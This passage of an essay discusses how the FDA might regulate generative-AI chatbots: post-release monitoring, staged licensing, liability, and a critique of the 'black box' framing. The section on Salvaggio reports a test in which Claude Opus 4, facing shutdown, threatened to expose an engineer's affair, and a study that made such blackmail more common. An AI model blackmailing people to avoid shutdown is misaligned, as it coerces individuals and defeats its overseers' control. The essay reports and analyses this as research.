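The FDA's discussion paper is not binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that formal policy could be years away. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

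### Testing that continues after approval

Regulating chatbots like medicines would require a way to handle updates. In its paper, the FDA suggests putting a changed device through the same standard tests as the original. The agency also asks how manufacturers should handle changes that a foundation model's developer makes, since an app's maker might not hear of them in time.

Standard tests of a model take hours or days, but a trial of whether users become dependent on it takes months. The developer may release another version before the trial ends. A company could run one long trial, record how the tested version behaves, and repeat the trial only when an update noticeably changes that behaviour. This assumes that models that behave similarly affect users similarly, which seems reasonable for small changes but would need checking.

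Another answer is to release a system in stages. In an interview in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, a researcher named Bergman describes a licence for AI that provides primary care. The system would have to at least match the median human score on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, then work in a clinic while doctors reviewed its cases. Its licence would cover a limited set of tasks and expire after a year or two. A companion app could similarly start with a few hundred volunteers, though each stage would have to last long enough for dependence to appear.

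Monitoring after release can catch harms that are too rare for a trial to detect reliably. Suppose that a chatbot talks someone out of seeing a doctor in one conversation in 10,000. A trial in which 300 people have 20 conversations each would cover 6,000 conversations and have a 55% chance of including no such case. A service with a million conversations a day would have about 100 cases daily, which monitoring could detect.

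The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It has already begun something similar on a small scale with a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts some products from advance authorisation while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

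Innolitics, a consultancy, favours the exchange because a trial tests only one version of a product, though its clients would also save money. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the November meeting that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Another speaker, Diana Zuckerman, doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with devices that change constantly. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's device centre has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to go through with it.

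Their doubts apply especially to emotional effects, because a company can't detect these effects from its logs alone. Monitoring would have to include regularly questioning users, including those who have left.

These proposals also leave out most of the chatbots that people confide in. At the meeting, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull, whose company makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk products. Zuckerman answered that kind of argument by saying that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, whatever the product's label. Her case is stronger, because a company can avoid the FDA's scrutiny by claiming less for its chatbot without making it any safer.

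### Accountability without explanation

Some critics object to unexplained systems even when they work well. If nobody can say why a system gave its advice, the person it harmed cannot challenge the reasoning, and the people in charge can avoid blame. London answers that regulators can keep developers accountable by restricting each system to uses for which tests have shown it to be reliable. This approach suits hospital systems better than companion apps, whose makers may never have said what the apps are supposed to achieve.

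*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. A chatbot that talks to a depressed person with no clinician involved is closer to the autonomous kind.

Responsibility can also be unclear for reasons that have little to do with the model's computations. An FDA adviser asked whether the developer, the clinician or the patient would be responsible if an approved chatbot did harm. Jacobson thought it should mainly be the developer. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that in practice the liability usually falls on whoever deploys the system. Abrams feared that companies would use the FDA's approval to defend themselves against people they had harmed. A complete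 explanation of the model might help a court divide the blame, but it would not settle these questions.

### Salvaggio on the black box

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the AI industry exaggerates how mysterious its products are. His main example is a version of the blackmail test described earlier, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, threatened to expose an engineer's affair in 84% of trials. News reports described such models as black boxes, which Salvaggio thinks invited readers to imagine hidden moral reasoning. He argues that the testers wrote a story containing a threat and a secret, left the model only two options, and got a fitting continuation.

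According to Salvaggio, much about how language models work is already known. They associate words in a vast mathematical space, and researchers can trace which words are likely to go together. The prompt, the training data and later training shape what a model writes. The opaque part is how training extracts particular associations from so much text and how the network's connections produce a reply. He considers research on this real and fascinating, and accepts that engineers cannot yet edit those connections precisely.

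He distinguishes this problem of interpretability from transparency, which means publishing system prompts, training data sources, the criteria for judging that data, and any changes a company makes to text entering or leaving the model. Companies could publish all of this now. The chatbot Grok, for instance, owed much of its distinctive character to an instruction in its system prompt to provide "truthful and based insights". When outsiders don't know what rules a model is following, he attributes that to "a policy decision" rather than a black box.

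Salvaggio is right about transparency but makes the models sound simpler than they are. He writes that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in a model's output. Yet post-training greatly changed how Claude answered an isolated user, and Sofroniew and colleagues made blackmail more common by strengthening a "desperate" representation. Researchers can therefore say more about such behaviour than that the model continued a story. Knowing in general how language models work also does not tell a company which users a new version will harm.

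The FDA's paper proposes a limited form of the transparency that Salvaggio wants. Developers of foundation models could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on a model's design, training data and known failures, and promise to notify it of updates. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to how a gel capsule maker can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules. Users would not learn more about the model, and the paper concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".
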